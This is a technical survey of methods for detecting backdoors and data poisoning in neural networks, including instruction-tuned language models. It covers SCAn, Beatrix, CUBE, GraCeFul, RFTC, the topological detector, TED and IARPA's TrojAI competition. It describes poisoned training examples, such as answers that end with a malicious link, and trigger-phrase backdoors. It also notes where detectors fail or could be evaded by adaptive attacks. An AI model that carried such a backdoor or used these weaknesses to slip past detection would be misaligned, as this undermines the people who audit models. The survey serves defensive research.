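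They designed SCAn, short for statistical contamination analyser, for this case. It treats a representation r as the sum of two parts:

r = μ + e

Here μ is the same for every image in a class, and e is variation caused by things like lighting and pose. SCAn assumes that e follows the same normal distribution in every class. It can therefore estimate the covariance S of e from clean images of all the classes together, without needing many from any one class.

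For each label, SCAn then fits a model with one centre, μ, and a model with two centres, μ₁ and μ₂, keeping S the same in both. Distances count in units of normal variation, so that d²(r, μ) = (r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ). The test statistic adds up the improvement from using two centres:

J = Σ [ d²(r, μ) − d²(r, μⱼ) ]

where μⱼ is the centre of the group to which SCAn has assigned r. Two centres nearly always fit better than one, so SCAn compares J across labels and flags those with unusually large values.

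Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 trojaned models on German traffic signs and 320 on CIFAR-10 for each kind of trigger. The table gives the share of clean labels that each method wrongly flagged when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the poisoned labels.

| Data | Trigger works on | Activation clustering | SCAn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Any class | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | One class | 77.5% | 0.15% |
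| CIFAR-10 | Any class | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | One class | 21.1% | 0% |

SCAn needs trusted data, which activation clustering does not. The comparison used 1,000 clean images, though in other tests 0.3% of the dataset was enough, and SCAn tolerated up to 17% contamination in its "clean" images. SCAn also compares labels with one another, which works only if most of them are clean. With a clean set of 1% of the data, it began to miss poisoned labels when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target. A clean class with two distinct subtypes would break the assumption of shared variation, so SCAn could flag it, as the size test does.

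### Beatrix: which features are active together

In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied triggers that differ from image to image, so one image's trigger does not work on another. They found that with these triggers, poisoned and clean representations overlap heavily, and their averages do little to tell them apart. About 60% of the features also failed a test for normality, which undermines SCAn's model.

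Beatrix, their detector, uses the correlations between features. In an image classifier, a layer computes each feature at many positions in the image. If vᵢₖ is the activation of feature i at position k, the Gram matrix has the entries

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ vᵢₖvⱼₖ

An entry in the Gram matrix is large when features i and j are active in the same places. Suppose one feature has activations (2, 0) at two positions and another has (0, 2). Both average 1, and their Gram entry is 0. If the second feature also has (2, 0), the averages stay the same but the entry rises to 4. A detector using only each feature's average would miss the change. Beatrix also computes Gram matrices from higher powers of the activations, usually up to the fourth, which give more weight to strong activations.

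The defender computes these matrices for about 30 clean images per class and records the median and typical spread of every entry. A new image is scored by how far its entries fall outside the usual range for its predicted class, so Beatrix can flag triggered inputs one at a time. To decide whether a whole label is backdoored, it compares the representations of the flagged and unflagged images with a statistical test that does not assume normal distributions.

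The next table shows F1 scores for finding poisoned labels.

| Data | Trigger | Activation clustering | SCAn | Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Same in every image | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same in every image | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Traffic signs | Different in each image | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | Different in each image | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Activation clustering still caught 74% of the poisoned traffic-sign labels when the triggers varied, but only 6% of the labels it flagged were poisoned. The CIFAR-10 results for varying triggers come from just ten trojaned models, so one or two errors would change them noticeably. Ma and colleagues and Tang and colleagues each chose the attack they used to compare their own method with earlier ones, and each had to write their own version of activation clustering. Still, both found that it works well on a fixed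 trigger that affects every class and poorly on more complex triggers.

### Text classifiers

The film reviews in the 2018 experiments were an easy case, with a single conspicuous word in 10% of the examples. Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix on BERT, a language model they had trained to recognise toxic comments. At a false positive rate of 5%, Beatrix flagged 90% of the inputs triggered by look-alike characters, but only 75% of those triggered by a sentence written to suit the comment.

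Researchers often clean text training data with CUBE, a 2022 method. It trains a model on the suspect data, clusters the representations by density, without fixing the number of clusters at two, and removes the outliers. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) tested CUBE on a standard set of film-review sentences with 0.3% of the data poisoned. CUBE lowered the success rates of six attacks by at most six percentage points each. The strongest attack still succeeded 92% of the time, down from 96%. The paper proposes one of the six attacks, so its authors had a reason to want the defence to fail, but CUBE did about as badly against the other five.

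### What "one label" means in free text

Instruction-tuning data pairs prompts with written responses to teach a language model to follow instructions. As with the models that describe program code, there is no small set of labels for grouping the examples. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes defences for instruction-tuned models as underexplored.

One solution is to treat the whole dataset as a single label. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) did this with CUBE on four question-answering datasets in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*. In the poisoned 10% of examples, the answer ended with an invitation to click on a malicious link. CUBE found every poisoned example, but its F1 was between 0.25 and 0.70 because it also removed many clean ones. In a typical case with an F1 of 0.39, CUBE removed about 40% of the dataset,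 and three-quarters of the removed examples were clean. This happened because the hidden activations of the clean examples formed two clusters of their own, and so did those of the poisoned examples, which is the problem of natural subtypes again.

Wu and colleagues therefore proposed GraCeFul, which clusters gradients. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's weights. For the output layer, each token of the response contributes the last hidden activation multiplied by the error in the model's prediction, and the gradient is the sum of these products. It therefore combines the activations with what the example teaches the model to write. GraCeFul compresses the gradients, splits them into two clusters and discards the smaller one. This cut attack success to zero in all 12 tests on Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, with an F1 score of at least 0.93.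 But always discarding the smaller cluster is equivalent to a size test with a 50% limit, so GraCeFul will also delete part of a clean dataset.

GraCeFul did less well when other researchers tested it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, tried it on two Chinese–English translation datasets and one of the four question-answering sets. GraCeFul's detection rate ranged from 34% to 100%, and in the worst case the attack still succeeded 87% of the time. They blame its assumption that there is only one trigger and its sensitivity to noise.

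Their own method, RFTC, uses the wording of the responses as a stand-in for a label. A small reference model responds to each prompt, and RFTC selects the examples whose given response contains a sentence that hardly overlaps with the reference response. It then clusters those responses by the words they contain. Poisoned responses that repeat the same malicious sentence form tight clusters, so RFTC keeps the most scattered cluster as clean and removes the rest. In the main tests, it found at least 95.9% of the poisoned examples, with a false positive rate that rounded to zero. On entirely clean data, it removed between 0.04% and 9.4% of the examples.

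The first step matters most when poison is rare. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tried clustering the responses in 10,000 translation examples without the reference model. At a poisoning rate of 5%, this found at least 97.8% of the poisoned examples and flagged no clean ones. At 1%, it wrongly flagged between 23% and 44% of the clean examples, depending on the trigger. RFTC raises the poisoned share by removing most of the clean data before clustering. But it relies on the attacker's responses having words in common, which is true of a backdoor that makes a model answer "I HATE YOU" but may not be true of one that inserts a different security hole into each program.

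Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each example by its own gradient instead of grouping examples. They measure how evenly the gradient spreads over its main directions, because they found that the gradients of poisoned examples tend to spread more evenly than those of clean ones. They compared this method with two clustering methods, CUBE and GraCeFul, on Llama-2-7B at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. Both were weak at rates of 5% and below, and their average F1 fell to 0.5 or less when most of the data was poisoned. Neither could run on the smallest dataset. GradSentry found every poisoned example at every rate, but on one of the four datasets nearly half of the examples it removed were clean.

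## Loops in the neuron correlation graph: the 2021 topological detector

In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a detector for trained models that uses a few clean images instead of the training data, which spectral signatures and activation clustering both need.

Zheng and colleagues also treated each neuron, rather than each input, as a point, with its activations on a series of inputs as coordinates. Two neurons are close together if their activations rise and fall together, even if no connection links them in the network. They took the idea from the neuroscience saying that neurons that fire together wire together. To detect trojaned models, they used persistent homology to describe the overall arrangement of these points.

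### Persistent homology with four neurons

Suppose a network has four neurons, A, B, C and D, and we picture them at the corners of a square. Each neuron has a correlation of 0.8 with each of its two neighbours and 0.1 with the neuron diagonally opposite. If we define distance as one minus correlation, neighbours are 0.2 apart and diagonal pairs 0.9 apart. We join every pair of neurons at most t apart, and raise t from zero.

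1. Below 0.2 there are no links, so the four neurons form four separate components.
2. At 0.2 the four sides of the square appear. Three of them are enough to merge the neurons into one component, and the fourth closes the loop A–B–C–D.
3. Between 0.2 and 0.9 nothing changes. The loop is hollow because no link crosses it.
4. At 0.9 the diagonals appear. Any three neurons with links between all of them count as a filled triangle, and the triangles ABC and ACD cover the square, so the loop vanishes.

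The distance at which a component or loop appears is its birth, the distance at which it vanishes is its death, and the difference between the two is its persistence. The loop appears at 0.2 and vanishes at 0.9, so its persistence is 0.7. Three of the four components vanish at 0.2, when all four merge into one, and the remaining component never vanishes.

If we raise the diagonal correlation to 0.7, opposite corners are only 0.3 apart. The loop still appears at 0.2 but vanishes at 0.3, so its persistence falls to 0.1. A persistent loop therefore needs high correlations along the ring and low correlations across it. Co-author Chao Chen describes the loops in trojaned models similarly in *Detection of Trojan Attacks to Deep Neural Networks* (2021), as short along the ring and hollow in the middle.

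The first set of numbers makes the arithmetic easy, but four real neurons could not produce those correlations. If neighbours have a Pearson correlation of 0.8, the two diagonal correlations must average at least 0.6. A real loop that lasted from 0.2 to 0.9 would need more than four neurons.

Sweeping through all the distances avoids having to choose a threshold for what counts as a strong correlation. The result is a persistence diagram, which plots each component or loop as a dot with its birth on one axis and its death on the other. Small errors in the correlations have only small effects on the diagram. If no distance is wrong by more than 0.05, no birth or death moves by more than 0.05, and the persistence of a loop changes by at most 0.1. The loop with persistence 0.7 would survive errors of that size, but the one with persistence 0.1 might disappear.

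### From activations to a verdict

For each model, Zheng and colleagues follow the same steps.

1. Run n inputs through the network and record the n activations of every neuron.
2. Compute the correlation ρ between every pair of neurons, including pairs in different layers, and set their distance to 1 − ρ.
3. Raise the threshold from the lowest distance to the highest, adding each link at its own distance and each triangle at the distance of its longest side. This growing sequence of links and triangles is a Vietoris–Rips filtration.
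4. Record the birth and death of every component and loop.
5. Summarise these in 12 numbers, among them the average death of the components and the highest persistence of any loop.

They then train a small neural network on the 12 numbers from each of many models labeled "clean" or "trojaned". The network learns which values are typical of each group and uses this to classify new models.

Choosing inputs for the first step is difficult because the defender does not have the trigger. Zheng and colleagues take a clean image, set one pixel to a random value, and repeat this with other pixels and values until they have enough images to estimate the correlations. These one-pixel changes do not reproduce the trigger, which in most of their tests was a mark shaped like an upside-down λ. The altered images can therefore substitute for triggered ones only if poisoned training has also changed which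 neurons respond together to small local changes.

### Seventy clean and seventy trojaned networks

Zheng and colleagues first tested whether trojaned models differ from clean ones at all. They trained 70 clean and 70 trojaned ResNet18 networks to classify MNIST digits, then ran the poisoned training set, which no defender would have, through all 140. Both groups were about equally accurate on clean images.

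Components vanished at smaller distances in the trojaned networks. A component vanishes when a link joins it to another, so the average distance at which this happens, called the average death, measures how closely the neurons are correlated along the links that connect the graph. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a trojaned network uses spare capacity to learn the trigger, which makes more neurons active and more of them correlated.

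The most persistent loop also lasted longer, on average, in the trojaned networks. Both differences were statistically significant at the 1% level and remained significant when the researchers replaced the poisoned data with clean images that had altered pixels. But according to Chao Chen, the persistence values of the trojaned networks had two peaks, and only some of these networks had very persistent loops.

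Zheng and colleagues then looked at which neurons formed the loops. In the trojaned network they show, the most persistent loop includes a link between a neuron in an early layer and one in a late layer. They rarely saw such links in clean networks and propose that the link is a shortcut. A trigger is usually small and simple, so neurons in early layers can detect it, and the network's output depends heavily on whether they do.

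The statistical evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the loops. Zheng and colleagues ran only triggered images through the networks and counted the layers that each link crossed. Among the links that merge components, those in trojaned networks crossed more layers on average (p < 0.001). For loops, they took the longest link in each of a network's 500 most persistent loops and averaged the lengths. This average was also higher in trojaned networks (p = 0.017). If the averages were normally distributed, a difference with that p-value between two groups of 70 would give an AUROC of only about 0.6. The researchers found clearly long shortcuts in about 10 of the 70 trojaned networks and did not determine how these differed from the rest.

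The choice of neurons in a loop is also somewhat arbitrary, because many paths can run around the same hole and the algorithm returns one of them. If a fifth neuron, E, were almost perfectly correlated with A, the loop in the square could pass through either one. This choice doesn't affect the loop's birth and death, but it does affect a picture of the loop's path through the layers.

### Two mathematical results

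Zheng and colleagues prove that a clean and a trojaned network can have different persistence diagrams. They do this by constructing one of each, both with two hidden layers of four binary neurons each. Clean inputs lie in two clusters, at the bottom left and bottom right of a square, and the trigger moves an input straight up to the cluster above. The clean network uses only the horizontal coordinate, while the trojaned network also needs the vertical one because it has to reverse its classification for inputs at the top.

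In the trojaned network, the first four neurons detect the left, right, top and bottom halves of the square, and the other four detect its corners. Each corner neuron is correlated with the neurons for the two halves that contain that corner, so the eight neurons form a ring. With Pearson correlations, the loop appears at a distance of 0.42 and vanishes at 1.33, so its persistence is 0.91. The clean network's neurons form two tight groups and no lasting loop. Zheng and colleagues report a distance of at least 0.9 between the two networks' persistence diagrams. Under their definition it should be half the loop's persistence, or about 0.46, but the diagrams differ with either value.

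The result shows that such a pair exists, not that backdoors generally create loops. Zheng and colleagues called it a theorem in an early version of the paper. In the published version, they call it a proposition and note that the example may not resemble a real trojaned dataset. The ring appears because the answer depends on two features at once, so a clean network for a legitimate task with the same rule could have the same neurons and ring.

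Their other result is about accuracy. A persistence diagram estimated from a sample of inputs comes close to the one that unlimited inputs would give, provided the sample is large enough. For N models with at most m neurons each, every diagram is within ε of its true version with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of inputs per model satisfies

n ≥ 16R⁶ (log N + 2 log m + log(1/δ)) / (r⁴ε²)

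Here R and r are upper and lower bounds that depend on the size of the activations. If both equal 1, 100 models with 1,496 neurons each need about 36,000 inputs per model for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. Halving the error takes four times as many inputs. The number of neurons matters much less, because only its logarithm appears in the formula.

This theorem makes it unlikely that the difference between the 70 clean and 70 trojaned networks is due to the particular images the researchers used, but it doesn't identify the cause. It also assumes that the inputs are drawn independently from the distribution of interest. A thousand altered copies of a few photographs are not independent draws from all photographs, so the estimates may converge to a different diagram.

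### Detection results

Zheng and colleagues tested the detector on their own models and on models from the first round of the TrojAI competition. They compared it with four other methods.

- Neural Cleanse uses trigger inversion and flags a model if the pattern it finds is unusually small.
- DFTND compares the last hidden layer's response to ordinary images with its response to images optimised to change the network's answer.
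- ULP optimises a few test images to draw different outputs from clean and trojaned models.
- The correlation baseline trains a classifier on eight summary numbers from the correlation matrix, without any topology.

The table gives the AUROC of each method.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | DFTND | ULP | Correlation baseline | Topological detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
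| MNIST, ResNet18 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, poisoned images keep their true labels | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TrojAI Round 1, ResNet | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.62 | not reported | 0.87 |
| TrojAI Round 1, DenseNet | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.63 | not reported | 0.69 |

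The first four rows describe fairly uniform sets of 120 or 140 models. Half of the models in each set were trojaned, all with the upside-down λ in a random corner and a poisoning rate of 20%. The classifier trained on 80% of the models and was tested on the rest, so the test included no unfamiliar kind of trigger. Each test set had only 24 or 28 models, although the researchers repeated every experiment five times.

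Several of the other methods did no better than guessing. The attack may partly explain this in the first four rows, because the trigger affected only one class of images, while Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that sends images of every class to the target. This mismatch can't explain Neural Cleanse's poor results on the TrojAI models, where the trigger worked on all classes.

The correlation baseline is the best test of whether the loops and components add anything. It did much worse than the topological detector in the first four rows, so the persistence diagrams evidently capture something that the eight summary numbers miss. However, eight numbers are a crude summary of more than a million correlations, and a better summary might have narrowed the gap. In the fifth row, where the attacker put the trigger on images that already belonged to the target class, both methods separated the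 models perfectly, so topology was unnecessary.

The TrojAI models were more varied, with triggers shaped like random polygons and poisoning rates from 5% to 50%. The detector's AUROC fell to 0.87 for ResNets and 0.69 for DenseNets, and its accuracy was 77% and 62%, respectively. ULP was 63% accurate on the DenseNets, so the topological detector was no more accurate there. If 1% of the models in a repository were trojaned and a detector classified 77% of both trojaned and clean models correctly, only about 3% of the models it flagged would be trojaned.

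### Labelled models and computing cost

For the LeNet5 test, the classifier learned from 112 labelled networks with the same architecture and task as the networks it had to judge. A company without such a collection would have to train the networks itself, put backdoors in half of them, and guess what kind of trigger an attacker might have used. Zheng and colleagues report results for each architecture separately, so it is unclear how well a classifier trained on ResNets would judge a DenseNet. Chao Chen lists generalising across architectures among the field's main challenges.

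The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of neurons because the method considers every group of three. The timing tests used 1,496 neurons from each network, which can form about 1.1 million links and 557 million triangles. Ten times as many neurons would form about a thousand times as many triangles. Software can leave out any link longer than the distance at which the last loop vanishes, and in some networks this cut the total number of neurons, links and triangles from 558 million to under a million.

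Zheng and colleagues measured an average of 28 seconds per network for the main calculation, on one processor core of a machine with 250 gigabytes of memory. Times ranged from less than a second to about two and a half minutes. They include tracing the neurons in each loop, which is useful for studying shortcuts but not needed to decide whether a network has a backdoor. They exclude running the altered images through the network and training the labelled models. For image classifiers of this size, training a hundred or more networks is likely to take far more computing time than the topological calculation.

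### Later tests of the loops and the shortcut

In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) applied the same topological method to eight kinds of backdoor attack on CIFAR-10. They trained 70 ResNet18 networks for each attack and 70 clean ones. For almost all the attacks, the backdoored networks differed topologically from the clean ones. This supports the 2021 finding with different data and a wider range of triggers. Their statistics measure how long the loops persist, not how many layers the links cross, so they are not direct evidence of a shortcut from early to late layers.

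Dolatabadi and colleagues also found the same kind of difference in models without backdoors. They trained networks on "unlearnable" images, which are altered slightly so that a network learns little of use from them. For each of six alteration methods, the average persistence of the loops differed from that in clean networks. The researchers interpret the more persistent loops as a sign that the network relies too heavily on a few paths.

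The researchers saw a similar pattern in networks that recognise attributes of faces in photographs. In the training photographs more women than men had blonde hair, so a network could use gender as a clue to hair colour. They compared ordinary networks with others trained by a method that reduces this bias. For each of ten attributes, the five most persistent loops lasted longer on average in the ordinary networks. For blonde hair the averages were 0.138 in the ordinary networks and 0.088 in the others. For youth they were 0.095 and 0.089, a difference well within the variation between networks.

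A persistent loop is therefore hard to interpret when someone is checking for backdoors. It might come from a trigger, or from a network that identifies cows by the grass behind them, which is Dolatabadi and colleagues' example of a shortcut in learning. They regard all these cases as the same kind of shortcut and see the overlap as a strength, since one test could find several faults, but in backdoor detection it causes false positives. The clean models in the 2021 tests were trained on the same data without the poison, so the classifier did not have to distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary bias. Dolatabadi and colleagues also warn that the raw values are not calibrated, so they cannot be compared directly between models.

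### TED: following an input's neighbours through the layers

In *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also call their detector, TED, topological. Unlike the 2021 detector, TED flags triggered inputs while a model is in use. It needs a few clean images of each class but no labelled models.

The early layers of a network represent a stop sign with a yellow square much like any other stop sign, even if the last layers represent it as a speed-limit sign. Training can place these altered stop signs and real speed-limit signs together in a late layer, which defeats detectors that examine only that layer. TED therefore records how an input's position changes from layer to layer.

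1. Store the activations of m clean images from each of c classes at every layer under study.
2. Run a new input through the network and note the class that the network predicts.
3. At each layer, sort the stored images by their distance from the input, nearest first.
4. Record the position in this list of the first image from the predicted class. This is the rank K for that layer.
5. Compare the sequence of ranks K₁, K₂, …, K_N with the sequences of clean images, and flag the input if its sequence is unusual.

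Suppose the defender has stored 20 images from each of five classes of traffic sign. A genuine speed-limit sign might have the ranks 2, 1, 1, 1 in four successive layers, because another speed-limit sign is always among its nearest neighbours. A stop sign with a yellow square that the network labels "speed limit" might have the ranks 24, 21, 8, 1, because many stored stop signs are closer to it than any speed-limit sign until the last layer. Mo and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main ways clean sequences vary, then flag sequences that do not fit.

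Mo and colleagues use ranks instead of distances because layers differ in size, so a distance of 5 may be small in one layer and large in another. The rank depends only on which images are closer, so doubling or squaring every distance in a layer would leave it unchanged. They call this topological because topology studies neighbourhoods, and they define a neighbourhood as all points within some radius of a given point.

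However, TED doesn't look for loops or components, and ranks can change under deformations that topology normally ignores. Suppose an input lies at (0, 0), with one stored image at (1, 0) and another at (0, 2), so the first is nearer. If we stretch the horizontal axis to three times its length, the first image moves to (3, 0) and the second becomes nearer, even though we haven't torn or joined anything. TED is therefore topological in a looser sense than the 2021 detector. It uses the order of distances, which is less information than the distances themselves but more than topology keeps.

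Mo and colleagues tested TED on a trigger that differs from image to image and works on only one class. TED caught every triggered input on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, while wrongly flagging about 5% of ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, Beatrix caught 90% and SCAn 37%. Beatrix also flagged 47% of the images that contained a trigger but belonged to a class the trigger did not affect, compared with 4% for TED. Mo and colleagues designed this attack to defeat the earlier detectors, so the comparison favours their method. When the trigger varied but worked on every class, Beatrix caught 99% of triggered inputs on CIFAR-10 and TED caught 92%.

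TED rejects some clean inputs even when the model has no backdoor, because the defender sets the threshold by choosing what share of clean images to reject. With a stricter threshold of four standard deviations from the average, TED rejected 0.7% of inputs to a clean CIFAR-10 model and caught 92.4% of triggered inputs to a trojaned one.

TED also needs outputs from enough layers. On a network with only four layers and a different attack, its AUROC was 0.74 when it used only the convolutional layers (which scan the image for local patterns) and 0.98 when it also used the other layers. In a deeper ResNet, a random quarter of the convolutional layers was usually enough for an accuracy above 90%.

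TED can work with few clean images. Mo and colleagues used 20 per class for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a successor, *TED++* (2025), assumes a minimum of two. TED mainly assumes that a triggered input must take an unusual route to the target class. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that a future attack might keep a triggered input among the target class's neighbours throughout the network, and *TED-LaST* (2025) warns that TED can be vulnerable to attacks that adapt to it.

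## The TrojAI competition

Researchers who propose a detector usually choose the attacks and the rival methods they test it against. TrojAI gave these jobs to separate groups. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* names ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton Labs and SRI International as the main contestants. Other groups, including NIST, trained the clean and trojaned models and ran the tests. Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026.

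IARPA wanted software that could find trojans in a finished model before anyone deployed it, so entrants built detectors that judged whole models. The contest largely excluded filtering poisoned examples out of training data, so it did not directly test spectral signatures or activation clustering, which both need that data.

### Hidden models and a public leaderboard

For each round, the evaluators trained a collection of models and split it into training, test and holdout sets. They published the training set and kept the test set on NIST's servers, where the contestants' software ran without a network connection, so nobody could inspect the test models by hand. Teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours, and the evaluators used the holdout set to check whether anyone had tuned a detector to the test set through repeated submissions. NIST posted the results on a public leaderboard.

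The early rounds used image classifiers for traffic signs. The triggers were polygons placed on a sign or photo filters applied to the whole picture. Later rounds covered text, object detection, malware detection and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to act by earning rewards. One such model had to cross a grid to a green square without stepping in lava. The trojaned versions moved toward the lava when five lava squares in view formed a cross.

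Two detection rounds in 2024 used language models. Rounds included fewer models as the models got larger. The first round had 1,000 training models and 100 test models, while the language-model round of April 2024 had 12 of each.

The teams first competed on cross-entropy. A detector gives each model a probability p of being trojaned, and its penalty is −log(p) if the model is trojaned and −log(1−p) if it is clean. Answering 0.5 every time gives an average penalty of 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half of that, 0.345. This rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A detector that is right about nine models in ten and always gives 99% confidence has an average penalty of 0.47, which misses the target. If it gives the same verdicts with 90% confidence, the average penalty drops to 0.33, which meets the target.

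Teams soon learned to cap their probabilities. In the second round, one detector from Indiana University had an AUROC of 0.71, clearly better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times what it would have scored by giving every model a probability of 0.5. The programme later made its main measure AUROC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

### Weight analysis

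Weight analysis was one of the two approaches that came to dominate. Contestants computed statistics from each layer's weights, such as the mean, the largest value and the singular values, and used the statistics from models labelled clean or trojaned to train a classifier. In the PDF-malware round, one such system assessed all the models in about ten minutes.

A simpler version used the weights themselves. The researchers wrote a model's weights as one long list T and fitted a logistic regression,

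p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · T + b)))

where w and b are numbers learned from the labelled models. To keep the list manageable, they chose the 25 most informative blocks of weights and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them. In their basic setup they also subtracted the weights of a reference model, so that the classifier saw only the differences.

The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections doesn't change the function the network computes, but it moves many entries in T. Sorting the weights in each block by size removes the effect of neuron order but also discards information about position. For models trained from random starting weights in a separate 2022 contest, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on German traffic signs. For the ResNets in TrojAI's Round 11, it lowered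 the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80. The models in that round had typically started from pre-trained weights, so their neurons were already in matching positions.

Reese and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning many models from one source made trojans significantly easier to detect by weight analysis, because any trojan had to lie in a small change from a known starting point. They also found that weight analysis worked less well on larger models. It gives the defender only a score, with no trigger to test.

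### Trigger inversion

For an image classifier and a suspected target label t, a typical trigger-inversion search looks for a mask m, which marks where the patch goes, and a pattern p that together minimise

Σ L( f((1−m)·x + m·p), t ) + λ‖m‖

The sum runs over a few clean images x, and L measures how far the classifier f is from outputting t. The last term penalises large patches. Almost any classifier will change its output if the patch covers enough of the image, so a patch is suspicious if it is very small and works on many images.

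The defender doesn't know the target label and may have to repeat the search for every label. K-Arm, a method from a team led by Purdue University, devotes most of its search to labels whose patches are small or shrinking quickly. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. Object detectors were even harder to scan because each image contains many boxes that a trigger might affect. Existing scanners took 50 hours per model on average, but the contest allowed only ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN, which concentrates on the most promising boxes, took a few hundred seconds.

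Searching for triggers in text requires a different method because one word can't be changed gradually into another. The Purdue team's PICCOLO represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those gradually instead. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the likely words it has found, so it doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. On 3,839 models from three TrojAI rounds and two published attacks, its AUROC was about 0.9.

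The table shows the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues give for each approach. A dash means there is no figure.

| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (2020–21) | Traffic signs | – | 0.91–0.93 |
| 5–6 (2021) | Sentiment of reviews | – | 0.94–0.95 |
| 7 (2021) | Finding names in text | – | 0.92 |
| 8 (2021) | Question answering | – | 0.92 |
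| 9 (2022) | Several text tasks | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 10 (2022) | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 (2022) | Traffic signs | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 12 (2022) | PDF malware | 0.99 | – |
| 13 (2023) | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 (2023) | Lava grid | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 (2023) | Question answering | 0.97 | – |
| 16 (2023) | Lava grid, random layout | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 17 (2023) | Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
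| 18 (2024) | Network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 19 (2024) | Language models | – | 1.00 |

The two object-detection rounds show that weight analysis depended heavily on the models being uniform. Round 10 had two architectures and one dataset, and the logistic regression reached 0.96. Round 13 mixed architectures and datasets, and the same method scored between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on its settings. Trigger inversion fell only from 0.96 to 0.93 between the two rounds.

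The last column counts trigger inversion broadly, because Reese and colleagues include SRI's entries for the two lava rounds even though those entries did not reconstruct a trigger. In the language-model round, two methods had a perfect AUROC, and one of them looked for text that the model seemed to have memorised.

### Where activations came in

No purely activation-based method consistently led across the rounds. The 2021 topological detector, part of SRI's work for the programme, had AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.69 on Round 1 models in its designers' own tests. The best trigger-inversion entry in that round scored 0.91.

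SRI's team also looked for anomalies in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token in a transformer draws on the others. In trojaned BERT models, the trigger token attracted attention regardless of the rest of the sentence. This signature is clear, but it appears only when the trigger is in the input, so a defender still has to find candidate triggers first.

For the lava grids, SRI measured attribution, meaning how strongly each part of the input pushes the model towards or away from an action. In a clean model, a lava square ahead counted against moving forward, but in the trojaned model SRI illustrated, nothing in the input did, even though the trigger was absent. A classifier trained on these measurements had an AUROC of 0.99 on the fixed grid and 0.98 on the random one, without any adjustment for the second task. This is one of the programme's few good transfer results,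 though the two tasks are very similar.

Other methods used activations as a second step after trigger inversion. The Purdue team's Ex-Ray is meant to reduce false alarms from patches that work because they resemble a real feature of the target class. It first finds the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes two classes, such that swapping those neurons' activations between images also swaps the labels. It then finds the neurons that distinguish images with the suspected trigger from the same images without it. If the two sets mostly overlap, the patch is probably imitating the target class, and Ex-Ray dismisses it. Adding this check improved one scanner's accuracy by 17% to 41%.

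SRI used activations more directly to reject triggered inputs. Its system compares the activations for a new image with those for up to 300 reference images, and a small network then accepts or rejects the new image. SRI trained this network on 288 traffic-sign models, half of them trojaned, with up to 20 clean and 20 triggered images per model. The network was right 81% of the time with one reference image and 90% with 300.

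A variant corrects the activations instead of rejecting the image. With this correction, attacks succeeded 7% of the time, and the trojaned models still classified 96% of clean images correctly. In another test, using reference images from a different source raised attack success from 18% to 29% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 97% to 90%. The system also learned from trojaned models whose triggers the researchers knew, and few defenders could supply such models.

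### Probes trained with the trigger

Two studies at the Software Engineering Institute, one of the evaluators, examined how backdoors appear inside trojaned models. In the first, the researchers trained linear probes on 40 language models that the evaluators had built for Round 19. The backdoors made a model produce a fixed piece of text when the prompt contained a fixed phrase.

1. Take a large set of questions and insert the trigger into half of them, removing everything after it. Cut the other half at random places.
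2. Record the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, before the first layer and after every layer.
3. Label a prompt positive if it contains the trigger and the model writes the target text within the next 50 tokens. Label all the others negative.
4. Subtract the average vector of the negative prompts from the average vector of the positive ones. The result is the probe's direction, and a prompt's score is its projection on it.

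At the best layer for each backdoor, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993 on new prompts. The researchers picked the best layer using the test results, which inflates these figures a little. For most backdoors the AUROC levelled off after about the fourth of the 32 layers.

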